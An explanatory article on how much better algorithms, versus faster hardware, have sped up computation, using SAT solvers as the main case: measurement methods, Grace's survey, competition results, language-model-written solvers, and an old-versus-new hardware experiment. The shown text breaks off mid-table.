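# How much better algorithms have added to faster hardware in SAT solving, computer Go and image recognition

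## What it means for an algorithm to improve while the hardware stays the same

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows to turn its inputs into an answer. Computers solve larger problems each year partly because engineers build faster machines and partly because programmers find procedures that take fewer steps. Algorithmic progress is the gain from better procedures alone, which can be a better result from the same amount of computation or the same result from less computation.

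Three fields have records good enough to measure how much algorithms improve when the hardware stays the same. SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true, or show that none exists. Go programs play an Asian board game that computers took much longer to master than chess. Image recognition systems name the object in a photograph. Since 2012, the leading ones have been neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large number of internal weights.

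Claims about how much algorithms and hardware each contribute have often gone beyond what has been measured. In 2010 the US president's science advisers wrote that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* cites this statement as an example of the bold claims people make. Checking such a claim requires a unit for measuring each kind of gain.

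Hardware progress means that newer machines do more computation per second or per dollar. It is usually measured by Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors (switches) on a chip about every two years. Transistor counts don't measure speed directly, but other measures of hardware progress have kept a similar pace. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a doubling time of about two years for the computation that a dollar buys on the graphics processors (GPUs) used in machine learning. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) summarises an analysis by Leiserson and colleagues, who treat Moore's law as over and expect further gains to come from chip architecture, software and algorithms.

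Compute is the amount of computation that a task uses. For neural networks, researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures speed. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimate the compute used to train a network by multiplying the operations needed to process one example by three, then by the number of examples and the number of passes through them. They multiply by three because working out how to adjust the network's weights takes about twice as many operations as processing the example. A network that needs a billion operations per image and trains for 90 passes through 1.2 million images therefore uses about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

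The number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training is the same whether the training took a week on a fast machine or a year on a slow one, so it helps separate the effects of algorithms from those of hardware. It leaves out some things, such as the time a chip spends moving data around, but in the training experiments behind *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, savings in FLOP tracked savings in running time well. For SAT solvers, researchers usually measure running time on one fixed machine instead of counting operations.

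### Less compute or a better result

An improvement in an algorithm can be measured by how much less compute it needs for the same result, or by how much better its result is with the same compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, describes both measures. On a graph of result quality against compute, they are the horizontal and vertical distances between the old method's curve and the new one's. Pilz and colleagues apply the same two measures to money instead of compute, so that cheaper hardware counts as well. They call the first an access effect, because more people can afford a given result, and the second a performance effect, because each person gets a better result for a given budget.

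The efficiency factor is the compute an older method needs to reach a given result, divided by the compute a newer method needs to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at the AI company OpenAI, argued for this measure in a study of image recognition, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). A factor of compute means the same thing in every field, but results, they point out, come in units that are hard to compare. A rise in accuracy from 89% to 94% and a rise from 94.99% to 99.99% are both five points, yet the first cuts the share of wrong answers by less than half and the second cuts it about 500-fold.

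The efficiency gain from a better algorithm can depend on the size of the problem. To sort n items, a simple method needs about n² steps, while quicksort needs about n × log₂ n on average. Ignoring constant factors, quicksort is about 100 times more efficient on a thousand items and about 50,000 times more efficient on a million. For neural networks, the gain may also depend on the target accuracy. Comparing results at a fixed compute budget avoids the need to choose a target result, but requires choosing the budget.

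### Turning factors into rates

An efficiency factor means little without the period over which it built up. The halving time is the time in which algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a fixed result:

halving time = period × ln 2 / ln(efficiency factor)

If a method needs one-eighth as much compute after six years, the requirement has halved three times, so its halving time, which is also the doubling time of efficiency, is two years. Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold gain over seven years, which gives a halving time of 15.4 months, close to the 16 months they report. Moore's law gives a gain of about 11-fold over the same period. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several recent estimates for large language models and converts them in the same way. A fourfold gain per year is a halving time of six months, and a threefold gain is a halving time of seven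 and a half months.

Records of running time often come as a yearly percentage reduction. If r is the fraction by which the time falls each year, then

doublings per year = −log₂(1 − r)

Cutting a program's running time by 50% in a year doubles its speed, and cutting it by 75% doubles it twice. A program that takes 10% less time each year achieves only 0.15 doublings a year and needs six and a half years to become twice as fast, whereas Moore's law amounts to half a doubling a year. A few percentage points matter more when the reduction is already large, so going from a 90% to a 95% reduction turns a tenfold speedup into a twentyfold one.

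### How the two gains combine

Suppose an old program on an old computer takes 3,200 seconds to solve a problem. A new program needs one-eighth as many steps, and a new computer carries out four times as many steps per second. The new program takes 400 seconds on the old computer, and the old program takes 800 seconds on the new one. The new program on the new computer takes 100 seconds, which is 32 times faster than the original because the two gains multiply (8 × 4 = 32).

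Measured in seconds, the program's share of the improvement depends on which change came first. If the new program came first, it saved 2,800 of the 3,100 seconds, or 90%. If the new computer came first, the program saved only the remaining 700 seconds, or 23%. Measured in doublings, the share is the same in either order. The program's eightfold speedup is three doublings and the computer's fourfold speedup is two, so the program accounts for three fifths of the improvement and the computer for two fifths. This is a logarithmic scale, and it is usually the one needed to make sense of a claim that algorithms contributed some percentage of a speedup.

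Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency factor of the methods that use it. Hernandez and Brown illustrate it by imagining the methods of 2012 scaled up with more operations, more data and some tuning, but no new ideas, and asking how much compute they would need to match the systems of 2018. By then, the compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold and efficiency about 25-fold, so they estimate that effective compute had grown 7.5-million-fold. They call this part of their work speculative because the 25-fold figure comes from image recognition, and most of the largest runs were for other tasks.

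Growth in compute also includes more than hardware progress. A 300,000-fold increase is about 18 doublings, and Moore's law accounts for only three of them in six years. The rest came from larger budgets and more chips working in parallel. Comparing algorithmic progress with growth in compute can therefore give a very different result from comparing it with hardware progress.

Multiplying also assumes that the efficiency factor is the same at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states that unless algorithmic gains are scale-free in this way, the product no longer describes what a system can do. On the graph, according to Epoch AI, a single factor is enough only if the old and new curves are parallel. The earlier quicksort example shows that they aren't always parallel.

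### Sharing out a gain in accuracy

Accuracy cannot rise above 100%, and doublings are no help with a quantity of that kind. Take an invented image recogniser, with an old and a new algorithm and an old and a new level of compute:

| | Old compute | New compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 50% | 70% |
| New algorithm | 74% | 80% |

Accuracy has risen by 30 points in all. The algorithm accounts for 24 of those points (80%) if it is added before the extra compute, but 10 (33%) if it is added after, with compute accounting for the rest in each case. The order matters because fewer mistakes are left to correct when the second improvement is added. The table gives no reason to prefer either order.

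The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the winnings of a team among its members, settles the matter by averaging over the orders. With two factors there are only two orders. If f(algorithm, compute) stands for the accuracy, then

algorithm's part = ½ [f(new, old) − f(old, old)] + ½ [f(new, new) − f(old, new)]

In the example, the algorithm contributes the average of 24 and 10, or 17 points, and compute contributes the average of 20 and 6, or 13 points. Together they contribute 30 points, so the algorithm's share is 57%. Three factors can be added in six orders, and the method averages over all of them.

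*A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties of this method: the parts add up to the whole, the order of the factors makes no difference, a factor that never changes the result gets nothing, and the parts scale with the result. No other way of dividing the total has all four. How the method handles an overlap is still a convention. The two improvements are worth 24 and 20 points separately but only 30 together, so the formula subtracts half of the 14-point difference from each. That is fair if nothing else is known about the two factors, but it doesn't show which of them actually corrected the shared mistakes.

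The formula also requires all four numbers in the table. The historical record usually includes only two of them, the old algorithm with old compute and the new algorithm with new compute. To get the other two, somebody has to run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones, or estimate how they would have performed.

### Katja Grace's survey of six domains

In 2013 Katja Grace, a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the first broad attempt to measure how much algorithms and hardware had each contributed to progress in the fields covered here, relying mainly on estimates. In announcing her work, MIRI defined algorithmic progress as better performance from a fixed amount of computing hardware. MIRI, a Berkeley group that studied the risks of advanced AI, wanted her data to inform its discussion of what an intelligence explosion might look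 like. In such an explosion, AI systems would improve the algorithms they run on, and each improvement would speed up the next. MIRI had already published a report on the question, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reasoned that if future minds are software, the history of software is some guide to how quickly they could improve. If algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. She also wanted to know whether progress comes smoothly or in jumps, because a single large insight could put one group far ahead of its rivals. She did not expect historical rates simply to carry over, because advanced AI would attract more investment and might do the research better than people. Her question is still open, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency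 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, attributes 45% of the uncertainty about whether such an explosion would happen to the rate of efficiency progress alone.

Katja Grace's "Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" covers SAT solving, game playing (chess and Go), factoring large numbers, physics simulation, machine learning and operations research, which here means mainly the optimisation programs that companies use for planning and scheduling. In a few cases, somebody had already run programs of different ages on the same machine, so Grace could measure the improvement directly. In the others, she subtracted an estimate of the hardware's contribution from the total progress.

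Chess shows how much rests on that estimate. The best programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, Elo being a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two ratings predicts the share of games won. Grace found several values for what faster hardware is worth:

- Chess programmers' folklore put a doubling of processor speed at 60 points. With a doubling every two years, hardware explains 30 of the 50 points a year.
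- Experiments from the 1970s suggested 200 points for each further level of search, at least for weaker programs, and one more level takes about six times the speed. That comes to 77 points per doubling, or 39 a year.
- A Swedish rating list changed its machines in 2008 and its programs gained 120 points on average. After allowing for the additional processor cores and a new operating system, Grace had between 0 and 30 points left for the doubled processor speed, which is at most 15 a year.

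Estimates of hardware's share of the progress range from under a third to over three quarters, depending on the source. Grace calls them very noisy and consistent with about half. Hernandez and Brown also note that the estimates involve a lot of judgement, and that in chess and Go all progress not explained by Moore's law is attributed to software. Any error in the hardware estimate therefore changes the software estimate too. The gain from a faster machine also depends on the program it runs, so the result depends on whether hardware or software is credited first. Subtraction uses only one of these orders, while the Shapley formula averages over them.

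She estimated that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, or between a third and a half of the total. The conversion formulas show that this range is an overall judgement, not an average. Her figure for SAT solvers, about 10% less time a year, is equivalent to 0.15 doublings a year, or 30% of Moore's law. Some of the optimisation programs doubled in speed every year, which is 200% of Moore's law. In factoring, she could not separate the causes of progress, because people had also used far more computing time on each new record. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), a reference page from a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, repeats her overall estimate "with low confidence", which seems right.

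She is more definite that the same progress can slow down on one scale and speed up on another. As a chess program's speed keeps doubling, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, while its Elo rating climbs by roughly equal steps. When she wrote, progress in machine translation appeared to be slowing when measured in percentage points of accuracy, but a point gained at 90% arguably helps the user more than a point gained at 30%.

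Whether progress appears to be accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. If a hypothetical system's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, then 95%, then 97.5%, the gains in percentage points shrink from 10 to 5 to 2.5. The share of wrong answers halves each time, which is steady progress. The number of right answers for each wrong one rises from 4 to 9 to 19 to 39, so the gains grow. All three descriptions are correct, so a claim that progress is accelerating needs to name a scale. Grace suggests measuring the output on the same scale as the inputs to find out whether self-improvement would feed on itself.

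## How SAT solvers improved and what their competitions recorded

The variables in a SAT solver's formula can each be true or false. The formula usually comes as a list of clauses, all of which must hold. A clause joins variables or their negations with "or", so it holds if at least one of its parts does. Here is a formula with three variables and three clauses:

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

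If a is true, c must be true to satisfy the middle clause, and b must then be false to satisfy the last one. These values satisfy the whole formula, and so does making b true and a and c false. Adding the clauses (not a or b) and (a or c) rules out both solutions, so the longer formula is unsatisfiable.

Three variables allow only eight combinations of true and false values, but each additional variable doubles the number, and practical formulas can have millions of variables. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) describes how engineers use SAT solvers to verify software, check that two circuits do the same thing and work out which software packages are compatible. No known method is fast on every formula, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Solvers are fast on formulas with a structure they can exploit, so a measured rate of progress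 applies only to the collection of formulas used to measure it.

### Guessing, propagating and backtracking

In the early 1990s the dominant method that could also prove a formula unsatisfiable was DPLL, which takes its name from Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values that guess forces (propagation), and goes back to change a guess when a clause fails (backtracking). This formula has seven variables:

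1. (not d or e)
2. (not a or not d or f)
3. (not e or not f)
4. (d or g)
5. (not a or d or not g)
6. (b or c)

Suppose the solver guesses in alphabetical order and tries "true" first. Making a, b and c true forces nothing. When d is true as well, clause 1 forces e to be true and clause 2 forces f to be true, which breaks clause 3. The solver backtracks and makes d false. Clause 4 now forces g to be true, which breaks clause 5.

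Both values of d have failed, so the solver goes back one more guess, makes c false and reaches the same two conflicts. It reaches them a third time after making b false, which forces c to be true. It changes its original guess and makes a false only after six conflicts. It then finds a solution with b, c, d and e true and f false, where g can take either value.

The variables b and c had nothing to do with the conflicts. If 20 variables that appear in no clause came between a and d in the branching order, DPLL would try about a million combinations of them and reach two conflicts in each.

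### Learning from a conflict

Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) avoids this repetition by working out why a conflict happened. It makes the same four guesses and reaches the same first conflict, in which clause 3 fails because e and f are both true. Clause 1 forced e because d was true. Clause 2 forced f because a and d were true. So a and d can't both be true, and the solver adds this fact to the formula as a new clause:

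7. (not a or not d)

This learned clause follows from the original ones, so adding it loses no solutions. Because the clause contains only a and d, the solver can backjump, cancelling its guesses for d, c and b in one step and keeping only the guess that a is true.

With a still true, clause 7 forces d to be false, clause 4 forces g to be true, and clause 5 fails. The solver traces the reasons again, finds that they all lead back to a, and learns the clause (not a). From then on a is false, and a few more guesses complete the solution. CDCL reaches two conflicts, compared with DPLL's six, and it would still reach only two with 20 unrelated variables in between.

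Clause learning first appeared in Grasp, a solver that João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah built in 1996. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) describes how solvers using conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) took over in the late 1990s, in what researchers often call the CDCL revolution. Most leading solvers still use CDCL, although it has known weaknesses. Green and colleagues note that it can need exponentially many steps on some formulas about whether a sum is odd or even, while ordinary linear algebra solves the same constraints quickly.

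### The techniques that made CDCL fast

Several other techniques helped make modern solvers fast. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) traces which solver introduced each one.

During propagation, a solver has to detect quickly when a clause forces a value, which happens only when all but one of the clause's parts, or literals, are false. Chaff, a solver from 2001, introduced watched literals to do this. It watches two literals in each clause and ignores the clause until one of them becomes false. It therefore skips most clauses at most steps, and it doesn't need to update its lists of watched literals when it backtracks.

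Chaff also changed how the solver picks the next variable to guess. Earlier solvers tried to satisfy as many clauses as possible with each guess, which took a lot of calculation. Chaff's dynamic branching keeps a score for each variable, raises it when the variable appears in a newly learned clause and lowers all scores over time. The solver then guesses the variable with the highest score, which keeps the search focused on variables from recent conflicts.

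A restart cancels all current guesses but keeps the learned clauses and the scores, so the solver can start again with a better order of guesses. Rsat won the 2007 competition with a method that restarted often and stored each variable's last value. In 2016 MapleSAT began to alternate between periods with few restarts, which suit satisfiable formulas, and periods with many, which suit unsatisfiable ones.

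Learned clauses pile up and slow propagation, so solvers regularly delete some of them. Glucose, which won in 2011 and 2012, counts how many separate guesses led to the values in each learned clause. It tends to keep clauses with low counts, because these are more likely to force values again.

Preprocessing simplifies the formula before the search starts. In the example with seven variables, g appears only in clauses 4 and 5, and the solver can replace both with the single clause (not a or d). Guessing that a is true then leads to a conflict before the solver has guessed anything about b or c. The preprocessor SatELite helped MiniSat win the 2005 competition by a wide margin. Inprocessing, which PrecoSAT introduced in 2009, applies the same kind of simplification during the search, when the solver has learned more about the formula. The hard part is deciding when to interrupt the search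 and for how long, since simplifying takes time away from searching.

### The jump in Marques-Silva's records

Marques-Silva later compared solvers from 1994 to 2008 on nine problems, and Grace reprinted his results. Six of the nine show the pattern. Times are in seconds, with a limit of 1,800.

| Solver | ssa2670-136 | bf1355-638 | design_1 | 4pipe_4_ooo | w08_15 | c6288 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
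| Posit (1994) | 13.57 | 310.93 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 |
| Grasp (1996) | 0.22 | 0.02 | 34.55 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 |
| Chaff (2003) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 17.47 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 |
| MiniSat (2003) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 110.97 | 99.10 | over 1,800 |
| PicoSAT (2008) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 44.95 | 71.89 | over 1,800 |

On bf1355-638, Grasp was about 15,500 times faster than Posit. That is almost 14 doublings in two years, compared with one under Moore's law. It is unclear whether Marques-Silva ran every solver on the same computer or used a machine from each solver's own time, but even a computer ten times faster would leave a gain of more than 1,500-fold for the algorithm on this problem. A separate list of his records gives quite different times for the same problem, 1,805.21 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, but nearly the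 same ratio.

A jump that large is not typical. On ssa2670-136 the gain between the same two solvers was 62-fold, and none of the five solvers solved c6288. Marques-Silva, one of Grasp's inventors, chose the problems in his list of records to illustrate fast progress. The comparison also shows little sign of steady progress after 2003. PicoSAT was slower than the version of MiniSat from five years earlier on four of the seven problems that both solved, although all four took less than a second.

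Such records are good evidence that clause learning could turn a hopeless problem into a trivial one. We can't use them to estimate an average rate of improvement, because somebody picked the problems after seeing how much solvers had improved on them. Grace therefore gives more weight to competitions, whose organisers choose the problems before anyone knows the results.

### What Grace found in three competitions

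The SAT Competition, which began in its present form in 2002, runs all entrants on the same machines and publishes every running time. Grace used results from the 2007, 2009 and 2011 competitions, which together recorded about 190,000 running times on 3,015 problems. Some problems came from industry, some were handcrafted, and the organisers generated the rest at random.

She found 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions and that some entrant had solved. For each one, she compared the fastest time in the earlier competition with the fastest time two years later. The hardware changed little. The organisers used the same 3.00 GHz processors in 2007 and 2009, then switched in 2011 to a newer model with a slower 2.67 GHz clock but more memory and a larger cache.

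The times ranged over about six orders of magnitude, so Grace gave the problems equal weight by setting each problem's first time to 1, scaling its later time to match, and averaging the later times. Suppose one problem takes 1 second in both years and another takes 1,000 seconds in the first year and 100 in the second. The total time falls by about 90%, which almost entirely reflects the harder problem, while Grace's average falls by 45%, from 1 to 0.55.

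For the random problems she had to use another method, because the organisers generated new ones each year from the same 25 or so distributions. About half of the problems in each distribution are satisfiable and half are not, and the two halves take very different amounts of time, so the median jumps around. She compared the 25th and 75th percentiles of the fastest times instead. The last column of this table converts her yearly reductions into doublings of speed:

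| Problems | Time after two years (first time = 1) | Less time per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and handcrafted, all | 0.65 | 19% | 0.30 |
| – at first under 1 second | 0.83 | 9% | 0.14 |
| – at first 1 to 100 seconds | 0.74 | 14% | 0.22 |
| – at first over 100 seconds | 0.58 | 24% | 0.40 |
| Random, 25th percentile | 0.78 | 12% | 0.18 |
| Random, 75th percentile | 0.51 | 29% | 0.49 |

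Solvers generally improved more on harder problems. The pattern was even stronger at the 25th percentile of the random problems, where problem types that had taken less than a second took longer to solve and those that had taken over 100 seconds took about an eighth as long. Solving times for industrial and handcrafted problems fell 13% a year from 2007 to 2009 and 36% a year from 2009 to 2011. Grace doubts that the new processors explain the difference. However, only 51 of the 189 comparisons come from the later period, and most of those involve hard problems.

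In her summary, Grace puts the improvement at 5–15% a year, depending on the type of problem. Several of her own results are higher, including the 19% average for industrial and handcrafted problems and the 29% for the harder random ones. The middle of her range, 10% a year, gives half as many doublings as the 19% average, and both fall well short of the half a doubling a year that Moore's law gives. Only the 75th percentile of the random problems kept pace with Moore's law, so these figures alone don't show that algorithms contributed as much as hardware.

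Grace thinks that her equal weighting understates progress, because running times depend partly on luck. If a problem takes either 5 or 20 seconds, with equal probability, in both years, nothing has improved and a fair measure would give 1. But the four possible ratios of the later time to the earlier one are 1, 4, ¼ and 1, and their average is 1.56, which looks like a slowdown. Equal weighting gives too much influence to comparisons in which the earlier time happened to be fast.

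Averaging ratios also gives a different result from averaging doublings. Grace found that the ratios were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, apart from a few problems that became much slower. If the spread were exactly even, the average ratio would be 0.5, which is one doubling in two years, but the average number of doublings per problem would be 1.44. A measure based on doublings would therefore put SAT solvers closer to Moore's law and perhaps above it. Grace also left out problems that no solver could finish in one of the two years, so her averages exclude the step from unsolvable to solvable, the most dramatic change in Marques-Silva's records.

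The results could also overstate progress, because the organisers publish the problems and developers could have tuned their solvers to the ones that were reused. Grace considers this effect small because solvers improved more on the random problems, which were new each time, than on the repeated ones. Her table supports this only at the 75th percentile, since at the 25th, solvers improved less on the random problems.

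Her data end in 2011. Marques-Silva in 2019 and Sakallah in 2023 both said that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough for nearly two decades. Biere and colleagues dispute this, having found small gains in most years and a larger jump every three to five years. When Biere reran past winners on the 2022 competition's problems, using identical machines, the winners of 2016, 2017 and 2018 each solved 237 and the winner of 2021 solved 284. Biere and colleagues acknowledge an interest in the outcome, since all of them have organised or entered the competition. They also point out that developers test new ideas on problems from earlier competitions, which favours newer solvers on older problems, though the 2021 winner had no such advantage on the 2022 problems.

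### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

Modern competitions rank solvers by PAR-2 score, where lower is better. The score is the average running time, with each unsolved problem counted as twice the time limit. If the limit is 5,000 seconds, an unsolved problem counts as 10,000.

The main track of the 2025 competition, for solvers that run on a single processor core, had 400 problems. Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025), in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, list these leaders:

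| Solver | Problems solved | PAR-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| AE-Kissat-MAB | 327 | 2,264.73 |
| Kissat-public | 321 | 2,423.38 |
| Kissat-VSA | 317 | 2,478.45 |

All three solvers descend from Kissat, which Armin Biere and his colleagues introduced in 2020. About four fifths of the winner's score comes from the 73 problems it didn't solve. Its advantage was on satisfiable formulas, where it solved 173 and Kissat-public solved 163. A different solver, CaDiCaL, came first on unsatisfiable formulas.

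In 2026 satsuma-iter+kissat won the main track, solving 276 problems, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, a research group in Karlsruhe that entered two other tracks. The solver combines Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that finds symmetries in a formula so the search doesn't have to explore equivalent cases separately.

Winning totals from different years can't measure progress, because the organisers choose new problems each year and the machines have changed too. The drop from 327 to 276 therefore doesn't mean that solvers got worse. In 2025 the competition moved to a cluster that offered 30 GB of memory instead of 128 GB, and some runs crashed on very large formulas. The problems also get harder as solvers improve. In 2025 the SAT Competition required each team to contribute 20 new problems, including at least ten that MiniSat couldn't solve in a minute but the team's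 own solver could solve in an hour. Measuring progress requires repeated problems, as in Grace's analysis, or old solvers running on new problems.

The 2026 results give some idea of what extra hardware achieves within one year. SAtRes' own solver, Mallob, solved 300 problems with 32 cores and a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 301 with 800 cores and a limit of 200 seconds. These runs allowed 6.4 and 32 times as much processor time per problem as the main track, and each solved about 9% more problems than the main track's winner. The solvers differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hardware, but it suggests that the number of solved problems grows slowly with computation.

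### Solvers that language models rewrite

Language models, the AI systems that generate text and program code, have recently begun to help improve solvers. SAT suits them because a computer can check the results. If a solver finds a solution, a checker inserts the values into the formula. If the solver reports that no solution exists, it must supply a proof that a separate program can verify. Green and colleagues report that the developers of AE-Kissat-MAB, the 2025 winner, used language models to optimise existing code. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, which sets out the rules for 2026, gives solvers that AI has written or tuned a separate ranking and excludes them from the regular prizes.

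In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents rewrite whole solvers. Their system, SATLUTION, started from five entrants in the 2024 competition, most of them variants of Kissat. The University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* records that the newest version of Kissat took all three first places in that year's main track. In each cycle of SATLUTION, one agent planned a change and another wrote the code. The revised solver had to handle 115 simple formulas without crashing or giving a wrong answer, then pass checks of its solutions and proofs on harder formulas. If it passed both tests, it ran on the 400 problems of the 2024 competition, which took about an hour on 800 processor nodes.

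After about 70 cycles, Yu and colleagues tested the resulting solvers on the problems of the 2025 competition, which the agents had never seen. The best one solved 347. On the same machines, the official winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334 and Kissat-public solved 331, so the agents' gain over the winner was 13 problems, or 4%. The two official solvers had solved only 327 and 321 in the competition itself, which Yu and colleagues attribute to differences in hardware. The change of machines therefore added 7 and 10 problems, compared with 13 from the agents' rewriting.

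Yu and colleagues describe the 2025 winners as human-designed, which is not quite right given how AE-Kissat-MAB was developed. They also relied on human guidance, writing the initial rules on correctness, testing and basic solver design. In an early trial of 20 cycles without these rules, seven cycles failed and eight produced much slower solvers. The agents' changes included new ways to choose among clause-learning methods and more compact storage of watched literals. Yu and colleagues could not isolate the effect of any one change because the agents had added more than 10,000 lines of closely connected code. SATLUTION did not compete in 2025, and other groups can't easily repeat the test because its code is not public.

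In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave the model a much smaller task. Kissat and CaDiCaL are too long and intricate for this approach, so the researchers wrote ModSAT, a simpler CDCL solver with seven replaceable functions for decisions such as when to restart and how to update variables' scores. Their system, AutoModSAT, uses a language model to write new versions of these functions, up to 50 times for each collection of problems, and keeps the versions that run faster. One resulting restart function compares the quality of recent learned clauses with a longer-term average and restarts fully when the recent ones are at least 20% worse.

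On 11 collections of 20 to 88 problems each, AutoModSAT's PAR-2 scores were about 40% lower than ModSAT's and on average more than 30% lower than those of Kissat and CaDiCaL. In a fairer comparison, with versions of Kissat and CaDiCaL that a conventional program had tuned to each collection, AutoModSAT matched or beat them on eight of the 11. Tuned Kissat won easily on one of the others, mostly because the tuning had switched off two simplification steps that AutoModSAT couldn't control. Each solver worked well on new problems of the kind it had been developed for and poorly on other kinds. Sun reports more modest results for a related system, AutoSAT, which beat MiniSat and its tuned versions on 12 of 19 collections but beat Kissat and its tuned versions on only four.

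Green and colleagues took specialisation further and had an agent write a new solver for each of 189 families of formulas. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, worked with 80% of each family's formulas, and the solver was tested on the other 20%. They compared each solver with whichever of the last four competition winners did best on that family. The specialised solvers were better on 64% of the families, and their PAR-2 scores were on average 12 times lower, or five times lower when the time for checking answers is included. A fivefold gain is 2.3 doublings, or more than four years of Moore's law. Each solver cost $37 on average. These ratios don't measure speed alone, because PAR-2 counted a problem unsolved after 600 seconds as 1,200 seconds, however long the solver would really have taken.

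The gains came from matching known methods to the problem, and Green and colleagues found no new algorithms in the code. For example, one family of formulas encodes the problem of placing rooks on a chessboard. A general solver works only with the clauses and has to search, but the specialised solver detects the chessboard structure and proves that there are more rooks than the rows can hold. People could have written such solvers before, but it was rarely worth their time. Grace's method would count these gains in full, because it takes the fastest time of any entrant on each problem. A ranking of general solvers would not include them unless somebody combined the specialised solvers into one program. Green and colleagues did this with more than a hundred prototypes, and the combined program won what they call the SAT track of the 2026 competition.

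A specialised solver can fail badly when a formula differs from its examples. In one family, the test set happened to include a formula with its variables renamed and its clauses reordered, which the agent had never seen, and the specialised solver scored 10,000 times worse than the general one. Green and colleagues also tried the approach in five working systems. It beat the existing tools on new tasks in the two that compare circuits, although in one the specialised solver could handle only half of the new cases. In a system that checks C programs for errors, it was slower than the solvers already in use.

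## Old and new SAT solvers on old and new computers

The SAT Competition's records show the gain from better algorithms but not the gain from faster hardware. In 2020 Fichte and colleagues measured both in one experiment, which they called a time leap challenge. It compared three early solvers running on a computer from 2019 (Team HW, for hardware) with three recent solvers running on a computer from 1999 (Team SW, for software). They took the idea from Sebastian Stiller, who had proposed a similar contest as a thought experiment about optimisation programs. They also ran the early solvers on the old computer and the recent ones on the new computer, which gives all four numbers that the Shapley formula needs.

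### The formulas, the solvers and the machines

The formulas had to be solvable by the old solvers without being trivial for the new ones. The oldest public collection, from 1992 and 1993, was too easy, as Glucose solved almost all of its 241 formulas in less than a second each. Most of the more than 50,000 formulas in SATLIB were also easy, and some formulas from recent competitions were too large for the old computer. Fichte and colleagues chose a collection of 200 formulas. In a trial on a modern machine, Glucose solved 189 of them, taking 86 seconds on average.

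*Robust Benchmark Set Selection for Boolean Constraint Solvers* (Hoos, Kaufmann and colleagues) describes the method used to build this collection. The method samples formulas from a larger pool, here the competitions of 2009 and 2012, while controlling how hard they are. The selection tool's web page, Potassco's *Benchmark Set Selection*, adds that it filters out formulas that are too hard or too easy. The 200 formulas therefore suit solvers from around 2010. MiniSat's 2008 version could already solve 178 of them on the new computer, so a solver from 2019 can solve at most 22 more.

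Working copies of the old solvers were hard to find, and Fichte and colleagues compare the search to "digging through a burnt library". The source code of siege, a solver from 2003, seems to be lost, though a compiled version still runs. BerkMin would not start on a modern system. The old solvers tested were Grasp (1996), zChaff (a 2001 version of Chaff) and siege. The new ones were Glucose (2016), CaDiCaL (2019) and MapleSat19, the winner of the 2019 competition. All six learn clauses from conflicts, so the experiment leaves out the step from DPLL to CDCL. It also leaves out solvers that use many processor cores, because the old hardware had nothing comparable.

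The old computer had a Pentium III processor running at 467 MHz and 1.5 GB of memory. An even older Pentium II was available, but it could make full use of only 512 MB, too little for a modern operating system. The new computer had Xeon processors running at 3 GHz. On either machine, each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory per formula. The memory limit was chosen because Intel computers from around 2002 rarely had more. Both machines ran recent versions of Linux, and the researchers used recent compilers wherever they had the source code. The old solvers also benefited from these better compilers and operating systems, so those improvements don't count as progress in SAT solving in this experiment.

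Hardware progress here means faster solving on a single core. Moore's law predicts about a thousand times as many transistors after 20 years, but the new processor's clock was only 6.4 times as fast. Many of the extra transistors went into additional cores, which a solver running on one core can't use. Fichte and colleagues later tested a 64-core processor from 2020 with a slower clock, and their solvers did slightly worse on it than on the Xeon.

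### Dividing the gain

In the original experiment, the solvers solved this many of the 200 formulas. The combined rows count every formula that at least one of the three solvers solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| **Old solvers, average** | **53** | **80** |
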